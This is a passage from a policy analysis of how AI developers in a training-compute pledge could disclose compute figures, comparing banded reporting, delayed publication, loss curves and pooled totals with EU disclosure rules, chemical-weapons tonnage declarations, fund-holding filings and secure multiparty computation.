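The significant figures are minimums. The parameter bands are 1–500 million, 500 million–5 billion, 5–15 billion, 15–50 billion, 50–100 billion, 100–500 billion, 500 billion–1 trillion, and over 1 trillion. They vary widely in width. For example, the top of the band is twice the bottom for a model with 80 billion parameters, but five times the bottom for one with 200 billion.

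Regulators receive information from the form only when the AI Office requests specific items, for itself or for a national authority, and states its legal basis and purpose. Everyone who receives the information has to keep it confidential. Developers give downstream companies the part of the form meant for them without a regulator's request, and some of those companies may also be rivals. A rival that built a product on the model could learn the parameter band and, if it also had a compute figure, better estimate the amount of training data.

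National authorities can use a developer's energy figure to narrow the band for compute. Suppose a developer used 5 × 10^25 FLOP on H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, which takes about 35 million chip-hours. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run uses about 49,000 megawatt-hours. An official who received that energy figure and knew the type of chip, but not how efficiently it ran, could assume 30–50% of peak speed and work back to between 3.8 × 10^25 and 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That range is less than twofold, while the compute entry gives only a power of ten. A developer may enter "N/A" for energy if its cloud or hardware provider has not supplied the necessary information, but many large developers will be able to estimate their energy use.

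The form is also unclear about how to express an order of magnitude. A developer that rounds down would report 5 × 10^25 FLOP as 10^25, as it would any figure from 10^25 up to 10^26. A developer that rounds to the nearest power of ten would report it as 10^26. Under the second rule, an answer of 10^25 covers 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25, which includes figures on both sides of the EU's own threshold for systemic risk. The ambiguity does little harm here because the AI Office can ask for the more precise figure, but in a pledge it could make a compliant developer appear to be in violation.

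The arrangement is still a good model for a pledge, with an auditor in place of the AI Office. The auditor would see the compute to two significant figures and check that it matched the band shown to the other members. But the members should not copy the rest of the middle column, because others could use the energy figure to estimate the compute more precisely than the band allows.

### The EU's public data summaries

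Developers also have to publish a summary of the data behind each model they sell in the EU. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for the size of the dataset in one of three bands. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion images for image data, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. The Commission chose "very broad ranges", totalled across all sources, to protect trade secrets. Developers do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

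Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares 11 entries filed up to July 2026. Six were in the top text band, five in the middle one and none in the lowest. The top band included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5, but also SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. By the usual formula, training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the reported band doesn't separate the largest commercial models from ones trained with a small fraction of their compute.

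OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) selects the top band for text, images, audio and video, which rivals would have guessed. The amounts also apply to every later release of the model, so even a much larger dataset would not change the bands.

A rival interested in how OpenAI works would learn more from the summary's dates and its sources of synthetic data than from any of the sizes. The summary gives 3 September 2026 as the day the model went on sale in the EU and mentions data collected as late as 6 August. That suggests OpenAI was still training the model, or at least preparing to add data to it, four weeks before release. The summary also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data.

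Other developers give more exact figures. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) selected the top text band for its Apertus 1.5 models and added that the data came to 17 trillion tokens. The larger model has 70 billion parameters, so if it trained on all the data, training took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers of open models have less to lose from disclosing such figures, since anyone can already download and study the models.

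These summaries are mainly meant to help copyright holders, so it would be unfair to judge them as evidence about compute. But they show how a band can protect a company so well that nobody learns anything from it, because the top band has no upper limit and the leading models were already above its lower limit. Members of a pledge should have several bands above the cap as well as below it, because a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and one of 2 × 10^27 would call for very different responses.

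AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracks and grades the summaries. It lists 80 summaries, and 46 models that the lab believes should have one but for which it could not find one. The lab gave the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied, so the number of missing summaries may fall.

### Tonnage ranges under the Chemical Weapons Convention

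A much older system combines ranges with inspections. Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists chemicals that can be used as weapons or to make them, but that industry also uses in large amounts. One example is phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now used to make plastics. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires governments to declare every site that produces more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical in a year, and to give the amount as 30–200 tonnes, 200–1,000, 1,000–10,000, 10,000–100,000 or more than 100,000.

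These bands are wide, and in most of them the upper limit is 5 to 10 times the lower. Governments report them for the past year and the year ahead, and must declare any extra production at least five days before it starts. The treaty organisation's staff can send other governments a list of the declared sites with their locations, activities and chemicals. The list omits the tonnage ranges, so a competitor abroad would learn that a factory makes phosgene but not roughly how much.

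The ranges have an edge at 200 tonnes because sites that produce more than that are open to routine inspection, so inspectors can see from the range which sites they may visit. The staff choose among these sites at random, with some weighting for geography and for what they know about each site. The range does not have to show that a country is keeping the treaty, because making large amounts of a Schedule 3 chemical for peaceful purposes is legal. Inspectors check that the site's activities match its declaration, but above all they look for the far more dangerous chemicals in Schedule 1.

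Inspections are limited in ways that protect industry. Governments get five days' notice, visits last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend them, and inspectors see a site's records only if they and the government agree that this would help. A country with 100 declared sites, including those that make certain other organic chemicals, can be inspected this way at most eight times a year. If an auditor checked developers at that rate and caught every lie among the answers it checked, the chance of a breach after a "no" in the running example would fall only from 15% to 14%. If a pledge had a dozen members, an auditor could easily check all of them.

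The treaty also has a gap that a compute pledge should avoid. A site that makes 500 tonnes but declares the 30–200 band avoids routine inspection, so its false declaration is less likely to be discovered. Another government could still demand a special inspection, but it would need some reason to suspect the site. If developers could likewise avoid an audit by reporting a low band, those with the most to hide would do so.

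Companies can also stay under a threshold by splitting their activity. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies, explains that the 30-tonne threshold applies to a whole site. Three plants on one site that make 10, 5 and 6 tonnes need no declaration, since the total is 21. Adding up the plants stops a company from avoiding declaration by dividing production within a site, but a company that made 25 tonnes at each of two sites would still have nothing to declare. An AI developer could similarly divide a training run between data centres or between stages to stay under a compute threshold.

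### When people believe an unchecked range

Without inspections, a reported range is an unverified claim. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such claims can convey when the two sides' interests partly conflict. A sender knows a number that a reader does not, and can say anything about it without penalty. The reader then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender wants the reader to believe a number somewhat different from the true one. If readers took exact figures at face value, the sender would misstate every figure, so exact figures cannot be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender can credibly reveal only which of several intervals contains the number. Under some further assumptions, the intervals convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

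Suppose a developer's figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, and the developer would like it to look 1.6 times smaller than it is. It wants to seem restrained without making investors think it has fallen behind. In the standard version of the model, solved in lecture notes from Columbia University, the loss to each side grows with the square of the error, and each band has to be narrower than the one below it by four times the sender's bias. A factor of 1.6 is a bias of 0.2 orders of magnitude, so each band must be 0.8 orders of magnitude narrower than the one below. The full scale covers two orders of magnitude, which fits a band of 1.4 and another of 0.6, but not a third. The only credible messages are therefore "below 2.5 × 10^26" and "above 2.5 × 10^26".

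A developer exactly at that edge would like readers to believe 1.6 × 10^26. If it reports the lower band, readers will guess the middle, 5 × 10^25, and if it reports the upper band, they will guess 5 × 10^26. Both guesses differ from the figure it wants by the same factor of 3.2, so it has no reason to prefer either band. Developers below the edge do better by reporting the lower band and those above it by reporting the upper one, so every developer reports its true band. If developers wanted to look smaller by a factor of 3.2 or more, even two bands would be too many for truthful reporting, and readers could learn nothing from the reports.

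The edge in this example is in the wrong place for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, and the members can't fix that simply by agreeing to move it. If they used tenfold bands with an edge at the cap and believed every report, a developer that had narrowly broken the pledge, by using between 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would prefer to report the lower band.

Crawford and Sobel's result depends on the sender not wanting to look too small, as well as on the reports being vague, so it doesn't show that a pledge with vague reports can do without checks. A developer that has broken the cap probably just wants others to believe it complied, whatever the true figure. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture compares this kind of situation to a firm asking job applicants whether they are good, when all of them will say they are.

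*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders who want the same thing whatever the truth is. In equilibrium, every message such a sender uses must bring it the same benefit. If "below the cap" won more trust than "above the cap", every developer would say it, and readers would stop paying attention. The paper shows that these senders can sometimes still convey information by making their favourite message less reliable. In its example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, only one of which is good. The think tank prefers the second reform but would rather see the first one pass than neither. If it sometimes recommends the second reform when the first is better, the lawmaker learns to follow that advice only half the time, and the think tank no longer gains by always giving it. This works because the think tank also benefits from its less favoured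 recommendation, whereas a developer gets no similar benefit from admitting a breach.

Checks change the result because they penalize lying. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) adds such a penalty to Crawford and Sobel's model. It might come from random audits, the effort of falsifying records or people's dislike of lying. Senders still distort their reports, but readers expect this and correct for it, and the distortion shrinks as the penalty rises. When interests conflict strongly, senders who can lie freely reveal nothing, but those who cannot lie reveal everything, even if they can stay vague or silent, through the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described.

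Bands are useful in a pledge mainly because they protect secrets, but they can also remove some of the temptation to lie. If a developer used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to appear to have used 3 × 10^25, it has no reason to lie when both figures fall in the same tenfold band, because the report would be the same. A developer just above the bottom of a band may still be tempted to report the band below. The temptation is strongest just above the cap, where a false report would hide a breach.

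## Publishing the figure later

When a developer delays its report, rivals still get the exact figure eventually, but the developer hopes it will be too old by then to help them. The length of the delay and the event that starts it determine how well this works and how much evidence the report gives everyone else.

### Four ways to set the date

The simplest rule is a fixed lag, such as six months after training ends. It covers every run, whether or not the developer releases the model. Developers could argue about when training ended, because they can resume pretraining a model that seemed finished. A calendar date avoids that argument. Every 1 July, for example, developers could publish the compute that each of their runs had used by 1 January.

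Under a release rule, the developer publishes the figure when it makes the model public. Rivals can test the model from that day anyway, so the figure adds to what they are already learning. But the developer chooses when to release the model, and may never release it. A deadline prevents an indefinite delay by making the figure due at release or a set time after training ends, whichever comes first.

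The last option is to give notice before training ends. The final figure doesn't exist yet, so the developer can report only its plan, or that the run is about to pass some amount. This gives the best warning but also reveals the most about the developer's plans.

Even a start date can help outsiders estimate a training run's compute. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, as 机器之心 reports. Within a week, Vladimir Nesov guessed in his reply to backslashN that the run would begin in January 2027 and use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

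Suppose a developer starts a training run on 1 January and trains at a steady speed for three months, using 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The run passes the cap of 10^26 FLOP at the start of March and finishes on 1 April. The developer then uses the model in-house for two months and releases it on 1 June. The table shows when the developer would have to report under different rules.

| Rule | Model released on 1 June | Model kept in-house |
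|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the run passes the cap | Mid-February | Mid-February |
| At release | 1 June | Never |
| One month after release | 1 July | Never |
| At release, or six months after training ends if that is sooner | 1 June | 1 October |
| Six months after training ends | 1 October | 1 October |

The EU and California chose nearly opposite timings. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the Commission expects them, in its guidelines, to estimate the compute before pretraining begins. In the example, a developer that settled its plan on 1 January would have to send the notice by 15 January, eleven weeks before training ended. The Commission must protect any trade secrets in the notice.

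California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model, so in the example the report is due by 1 June. Anyone can read the report, but it does not have to include the compute figure. A pledge could require the developer to notify an auditor early and publish the figure later.

### What survives a six-month delay

If the developer in the example reports one month after release, its rivals see the figure on 1 July, six months after training began and four months after the run passed the cap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give a sense of how long that is. They measure the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR, where they work, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.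 Over six months it grows by a factor of

2^(6 / 3.6) ≈ 3.2

In November 2026, the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, models could handle tasks of about 86 hours by the time a report came out on a run that began that month.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such trends overstate progress on real work. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times those OpenAI recorded in-house and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's in-house figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. The threefold growth may therefore apply mainly to tasks with checkable answers. If so, the delay is less alarming, but the report still comes too late to stop the training run.

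A six-month delay rules out only one of a report's three purposes, early warning. By 1 July the developer has used the model for three months and may have begun training a successor with its help.

Delayed publication can still deter a breach if the other members can do something about it when they find out. In Gan's model, a report that arrives six months after a secret restart leaves the leader some time to respond if the pause is a year old, but none if it is two years old. A breach can still lead to lawsuits and lost contracts after a longer delay.

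A delay can make lying riskier. By July, outsiders have timed the model, seen its price and tested its abilities, so they can check the figure against more evidence than they had in March. Some of the engineers may also have left the company and be freer to dispute a false figure. But the developer has also had months to adjust its records. To prevent this, the pledge could require the developer to make a cryptographic fingerprint of the figure on the day training ends.

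Delaying publication does the least harm to tracking the pace of training. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, a six-month-old figure is about half the current one, so readers can double it to estimate today's figure. This correction fails when the pace changes, and readers need the figures most at those times.

### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that requires reporting only at release could leave some figures unreported, which is worse than reporting them late, because a developer can benefit from a model without releasing it. The developer can use the model to write code, run experiments and generate training data for its successors. It could also use the model as the teacher for a smaller one and report only on the smaller model.

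SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and it does not count access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A model that only the company's own staff use therefore doesn't trigger a transparency report. The law partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer could write this summary without giving a compute figure. The EU's duty comes earlier, but it falls on companies that place a model on the EU market, so a developer that meant to keep a model in-house could argue that the duty never applied to it.

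A release rule would not have led to a report by December 4, 2026 on any of the three unreleased models in Anthropic's charts of that date. The charts rate models on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. According to 机器之心, the September model scored 181.8, while Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by December 4, scored 179.4. The November model scored 186.3, and Anthropic was already using it internally.

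A rule tied to the first internal use would have covered all of them. Amodei has suggested a cooling-off period of some days between training a new frontier model and using it for AI research. If developers adopted this, they could report to an auditor during the wait. In the earlier example, the report would arrive at the start of April, when the breach was only a month old, instead of in June or July.

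### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss curves

OpenAI published charts of its pretraining loss over time on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic did the same on December 4. These charts are part of the best recent test of what companies will disclose early. Neither company published the compute used for each model, but publishing loss involves the same questions about timing, and loss is probably at least as sensitive.

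A developer calculates loss on text the model did not see in training. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, which is why OpenAI calls its figures log-perplexity.

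GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, had a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's test text, and an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 47% and 48%, respectively. By the rule that doubling compute cuts the loss by about 3%, this small difference is roughly what a developer would get from two to two and a half times as much compute, so a rival could learn something useful from even the third decimal place of the loss.

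Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wrote that publishing OpenAI's measurements "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR employee, speaking for himself, agreed that publishing had a real downside for OpenAI.

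Anthropic had been more protective a month earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." After OpenAI went first, Kaplan noted that labs rarely share this kind of data and said Anthropic was responding in kind. McCandlish accepted a similar competitive disadvantage in making his statement about compute that day.

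These disclosures were voluntary, so they probably understate how much a mandatory rule would hurt companies. A company with an impressive unreleased model gains something by showing it off to customers and recruits, but a company that had fallen behind would be hurt much more by publishing the same chart.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, excluding the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Epoch AI's capability index did not speed up nearly as much over the same period, so the change in loss does not translate directly into a change in ability.

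In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) thinks METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation for the steep decline. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use well. The decline would then be a one-off recovery, not evidence that AI was speeding up research.

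There are also doubts about the measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. In a later note, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which could explain why the loss broke from its trend while the capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

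Cotra and Denain's post also discusses what additional data would help interpret the curve. Given the competing explanations, a compute figure for each model would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Pretraining start dates would help test gw's account of a backlog. Results on a larger set of text, measured per character, would show whether the bend was real. If OpenAI is still unwilling to publish compute for its newest models, figures for models up to early 2026 would at least establish the trend before the break.

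The two curves have different scales because the companies tested their models on different text, and some text is easier to predict. OpenAI used code from its own codebase, which Anthropic does not have. Anthropic's losses fall from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for the November model. These are less than a third of OpenAI's latest figures, but that does not mean Anthropic's models predict text three times as well.

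The companies also split text differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models give a sentence the same probability, with −ln p summing to 7 over its tokens. If one model splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 14, their losses per token are 0.7 and 0.5, although they predicted the sentence equally well.

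Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments are not hard. The companies would still need to use the same test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily. The dataset would have to stay secret, since a developer that trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. Until there is a shared test, each curve is useful mainly for comparing models from the same company.

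OpenAI's models illustrate Kaplan's objection that pretraining loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows their losses and their scores on Anthropic's index, both as listed by 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

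Kaplan also thinks developers could worsen their models' loss on purpose at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how training finishes. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be highly capable but would have infinite perplexity. They would still welcome a limit on loss if competent auditors checked the training code and data for such tricks.

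The break in OpenAI's trend came in February 2026, and the public learned of it nine months later. If OpenAI had also held back every figure for six months, the November 22 chart would have ended in late May and shown only about three of the nine months of faster decline. METR would have had much weaker evidence that anything had changed.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's estimated pace, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. This is a crude extrapolation from a short trend, but if it is even roughly right, a figure published six months late would describe a model that had not yet reached that range, after OpenAI had already passed through it.

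### How quickly a compute figure loses its value

A delay protects the developer if rivals catch up before they see the figure. The developer in the earlier example used a quarter of the compute typical for its model's test scores, so rivals could learn from its compute figure that a fourfold gain in efficiency is possible. Once they have made that gain themselves, they can learn little from the old figure.

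Estimates of how fast this happens vary a lot. The draft treaty discussed earlier cites a threefold efficiency gain per year, and the blogger tmychow assumes fourfold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the sources of such gains by training small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. They used at most 10^19 FLOP per run, a ten-millionth of the cap in the running example, so their results would not include gains from methods that help only in large runs.

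Progress has probably sped up since. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. If efficiency had been improving threefold a year and its pace doubled, it would improve ninefold a year. Assuming a doubling is generous, since METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests.

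The table shows how much of a fourfold lead would remain when the figure was published, alongside the growth in task length over the same period.

| Delay | Growth in task length | Lead left at 1.9-fold a year | At threefold | At ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2.1 | 1.3 | None |
| 18 months | 32 times | 1.5 | None | None |

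If efficiency improves threefold a year, a 12-month delay protects most of the developer's advantage, while a six-month delay leaves rivals a useful clue. If it improves ninefold, six months is enough. Faster progress therefore shortens the delay developers need, but also the time in which other members can use the report. A pledge that fixed the delay at 12 months because of an old estimate could protect secrets that no longer have any value. The members should review the delay each year, using evidence on efficiency that an auditor has seen.

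Other information in a compute figure loses its value to rivals at different speeds. A clue that a larger model is coming is worthless once the model is out. An estimate of the training data stays useful for longer, because developers reuse their data. However, a compute figure reveals at most how much data a developer used, not how good it was, and Patel and Han's results suggest that better data mattered more than better models.

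Developers also withhold compute figures for longer than competition can explain. OpenAI left GPT-4's compute out of its report in March 2023, and the best public estimates still depend on leaks. At a threefold gain per year, training has become about 60 times more efficient since then, so the exact figure would hardly help anyone build a competitive model today. Perhaps OpenAI has no reason to revisit its decision. A promise to publish "when it is no longer sensitive" would probably produce very few figures, so a pledge should include a publication date.

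### The 45-day lag on fund holdings

For decades, large investment managers in the United States have had to file a list of most of their US-listed shares, called Form 13F, within 45 days of the end of each quarter. A manager that buys shares on 1 January and still holds them on 31 March can keep the purchase private until 15 May, four and a half months later. Many managers spend weeks building a position, and the delay gives them time to finish before others copy them and push up the price.

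Copying an investor can still be profitable after such a delay. Gerald Martin and John Puthenpurackal studied the investments of Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, from 1976 to 2006. Someone who bought the same shares in the month after Berkshire disclosed them would have beaten the S&P 500 index by more than 10 percentage points a year. Buffett is an extreme case. He also holds shares for unusually long periods, so his old filings stay informative.

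*Copycat Funds*, a 2004 paper by Mary Margaret Frank and colleagues, examined expensive mutual funds from the 1990s, when funds disclosed their holdings every six months. It calculated what a copycat would have earned by buying the same shares after each disclosure. The original funds earned more before expenses. After expenses, the copycats earned about as much and possibly more, because they did not have to pay for research.

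More frequent disclosure seems to hurt the funds with the best information. In 2004, US regulators began requiring mutual funds to disclose every quarter instead of every six months. Vikas Agarwal and colleagues found in 2015 that performance fell more at better-informed funds than at others after the change.

Compute figures are probably harder to exploit than share holdings. An investor who sees a good position can copy it the same day, but a developer that learns of a rival's efficiency still has to discover the method. That could justify a shorter delay for compute than the share studies suggest. But a research lead can be worth far more than a single investment, so developers may want to protect even a small clue.

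Form 13F also has a gap that members of a pledge should avoid. It lists only what a manager holds on the last day of the quarter, so shares bought in January and sold in February never appear. A compute report that listed only the runs in progress on 31 March would miss one that ended on 30 March. Developers should report all the compute they used during the quarter, including compute for runs they finished or abandoned.

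Investment managers can ask the regulator to keep some holdings confidential for longer. Agarwal and colleagues found in a 2013 study that these holdings outperformed for up to 12 months, which suggests that managers often asked for secrecy when it was valuable. A pledge could offer developers a similar extension if an auditor had already seen the figure and confirmed that the run was under the cap. The extension should be public and have an end date, so that rivals know a figure is missing and when they will get it.

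## Publishing industry totals or company shares

Developers who do not want to wait can publish recent figures as an industry total or as shares of one company's compute. Neither shows how much compute a single training run used, which is what rivals most want to know and what a cap applies to.

### Subtracting one's own figure

If an auditor publishes the total training compute of two or more developers, each developer can subtract its own figure from the total. If there are only two, the remainder is the other developer's exact figure. If there are more, the remainder is the combined figure for all the others, which is an upper bound on what any one of them used.

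Statistical agencies have the same problem when they publish sales for an industry with one dominant firm. Many of them, including the US Census Bureau, have used the p% rule, under which an agency withholds a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within p per cent. The biggest risk is usually that the second-largest firm will work out the largest firm's figure. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the second firm knows that the first has at most T − x₂. That estimate is too high by T − x₁ − x₂, which is everything the smaller firms contributed. The agency therefore withholds the total if

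T − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

If five firms contribute 90, 5, 3, 1 and 1, the total is 100. The second firm can subtract its own 5 and get 95, so it knows the first firm's figure to within 5. A 10% rule requires a margin of at least 9, which is 10% of 90, so the agency can't publish the total. Having five contributors gives little protection here because the three smallest are too small to hide the largest.

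Five developers that each used 4 × 10^25 FLOP would pass easily, because any three of their contributions add up to 1.2 × 10^26, or 300% of the largest. But the rule assumes that contributors know nothing about one another beforehand, and AI developers often know a good deal. Suppose that one of the five used 1.6 × 10^26 and the rest used 4 × 10^25, for a total of 3.2 × 10^26. One of the smaller developers could subtract its own figure and find that the other four used 2.8 × 10^26. If it already knew the other three small figures to within 30%, it could place the largest between 1.2 × 10^26 and 2.0 × 10^26.

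A series of totals can also expose the compute use of a developer that joins or leaves. If the total rises from 2 × 10^26 to 2.9 × 10^26 in the quarter when a sixth developer joins, and nobody else has announced a large run, rivals will guess that the newcomer used about 9 × 10^25. Admitting new members in groups would make this guess harder, but there are few large developers to group.

### How little a total proves about a cap

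Suppose the five developers each submit the compute of their largest run every six months. At first each submits 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the total is 2 × 10^26. Six months later, one of them has broken the cap of 10^26 with a run of 1.6 × 10^26, while the other four submit the same figure as before. The total is now 3.2 × 10^26, an increase of 60%.

Readers would have no reason to find this increase suspicious. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, as they did when Heim and Koessler wrote, the total should double in six months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, or 100% and 73% every six months. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year. That is still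 58% in six months, almost the same as the increase caused by the breach.

If five developers each have a cap of 10^26, a combined total of 10^26 or less proves that all of them complied, because no developer can have used more than the total. A total above 5 × 10^26 proves that at least one did not. Most honestly reported totals would fall between those amounts and be consistent with either. Even a total of 6 × 10^26 would not show who exceeded the cap. If only one developer did, the other four could identify it by comparing their own figures, but they would have to reveal to one another what the total was supposed to hide.

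Adding up yes-or-no answers would work better. Each member would submit 1 if it had broken the cap and 0 if it had not, and the auditor would publish the sum. In the running example, the reader gives each rival a 15% chance of having broken the cap. With four such rivals, whose choices are independent, the chance that at least one has done so is

1 − 0.85^4 ≈ 48%

A truthful count of zero would eliminate this, and would reveal no more than four separate "no" answers. If the count were one, a compliant member would know that one of its four rivals had broken the cap, but not which. The member might then distrust all four, which could hurt the pledge more than naming the culprit would. Someone would need to be able to investigate confidentially before the members reacted.

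Totals show the pace of training much better. A sum of all the compute the members used would show whether the industry was slowing down, which is most of what Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina want the public to know. To separate compute from know-how, readers would also need to know which models the total covered.

### Adding up figures that nobody sees

An auditor has to see the members' figures to add them up. If the members do not trust anyone with their figures, they can calculate the sum themselves using secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic methods for computing a joint result from secret inputs.

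Suppose developers A, B and C used 4, 7 and 2 units of compute. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum. Developer A picks two random numbers between 0 and 99, say 31 and 58. It then chooses 15 as the third number so that the sum, 104, ends in 04, which is A's figure. It keeps the first number, sends the second to B and sends the third to C. B and C split their figures in the same way.

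| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 4 | 31 | 58 | 15 | 04 |
| B's figure, 7 | 82 | 11 | 14 | 07 |
| C's figure, 2 | 45 | 20 | 37 | 02 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 58 | 89 | 66 | 13 |

Each developer adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result, shown in the bottom row. The three results add up to 213, and the last two digits, 13, are the correct total. B learns nothing about A's figure from the 58 it received from A, because A chose that number at random. A real system would keep many more digits, so that the total would always fit.

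The method hides the inputs, but members can still learn about them from the answer. Developer A knows that B and C used 9 units between them, and B and C can find A's figure by pooling theirs. Similar methods can also count how many figures exceed a cap, or check a total against the p% rule before anyone sees it.

Boston has used a related method to study the pay gap between men and women. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers, wanted to combine payroll data that companies would not show to anyone. Computer scientists at Boston University built a web page that added a random number to each figure before it left the employer's computer. The university received the disguised figures, and the Council could unlock the random numbers. Each added up its numbers, and subtracting the Council's sum from the university's gave the true total. In 2016,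 69 employers with about 112,600 staff took part, and the results showed that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned.

The study shows that competing companies will use such a system and that it works with ordinary office computers. But with 69 employers, subtracting one's own payroll from the total reveals very little about anyone else's. A compute pledge might have only five or six members, so subtraction would reveal more. The employers also had little to gain from a false entry, whereas a developer that had broken a cap could enter 4 × 10^25 instead of 1.6 × 10^26. Nobody would see the false figure and the total would come out as expected, so cryptography cannot replace an auditor who checks each entry against the developer's records.

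### Antitrust limits on sharing data

Competitors can also use shared data to coordinate their prices or output, so antitrust law restricts what they exchange. In 1996 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set out conditions under which they would not normally challenge exchanges of price and cost data between health care providers. A third party had to manage the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each published statistic, and none could account for more than 25% of it. The statistics also could not allow readers to identify any provider's data.

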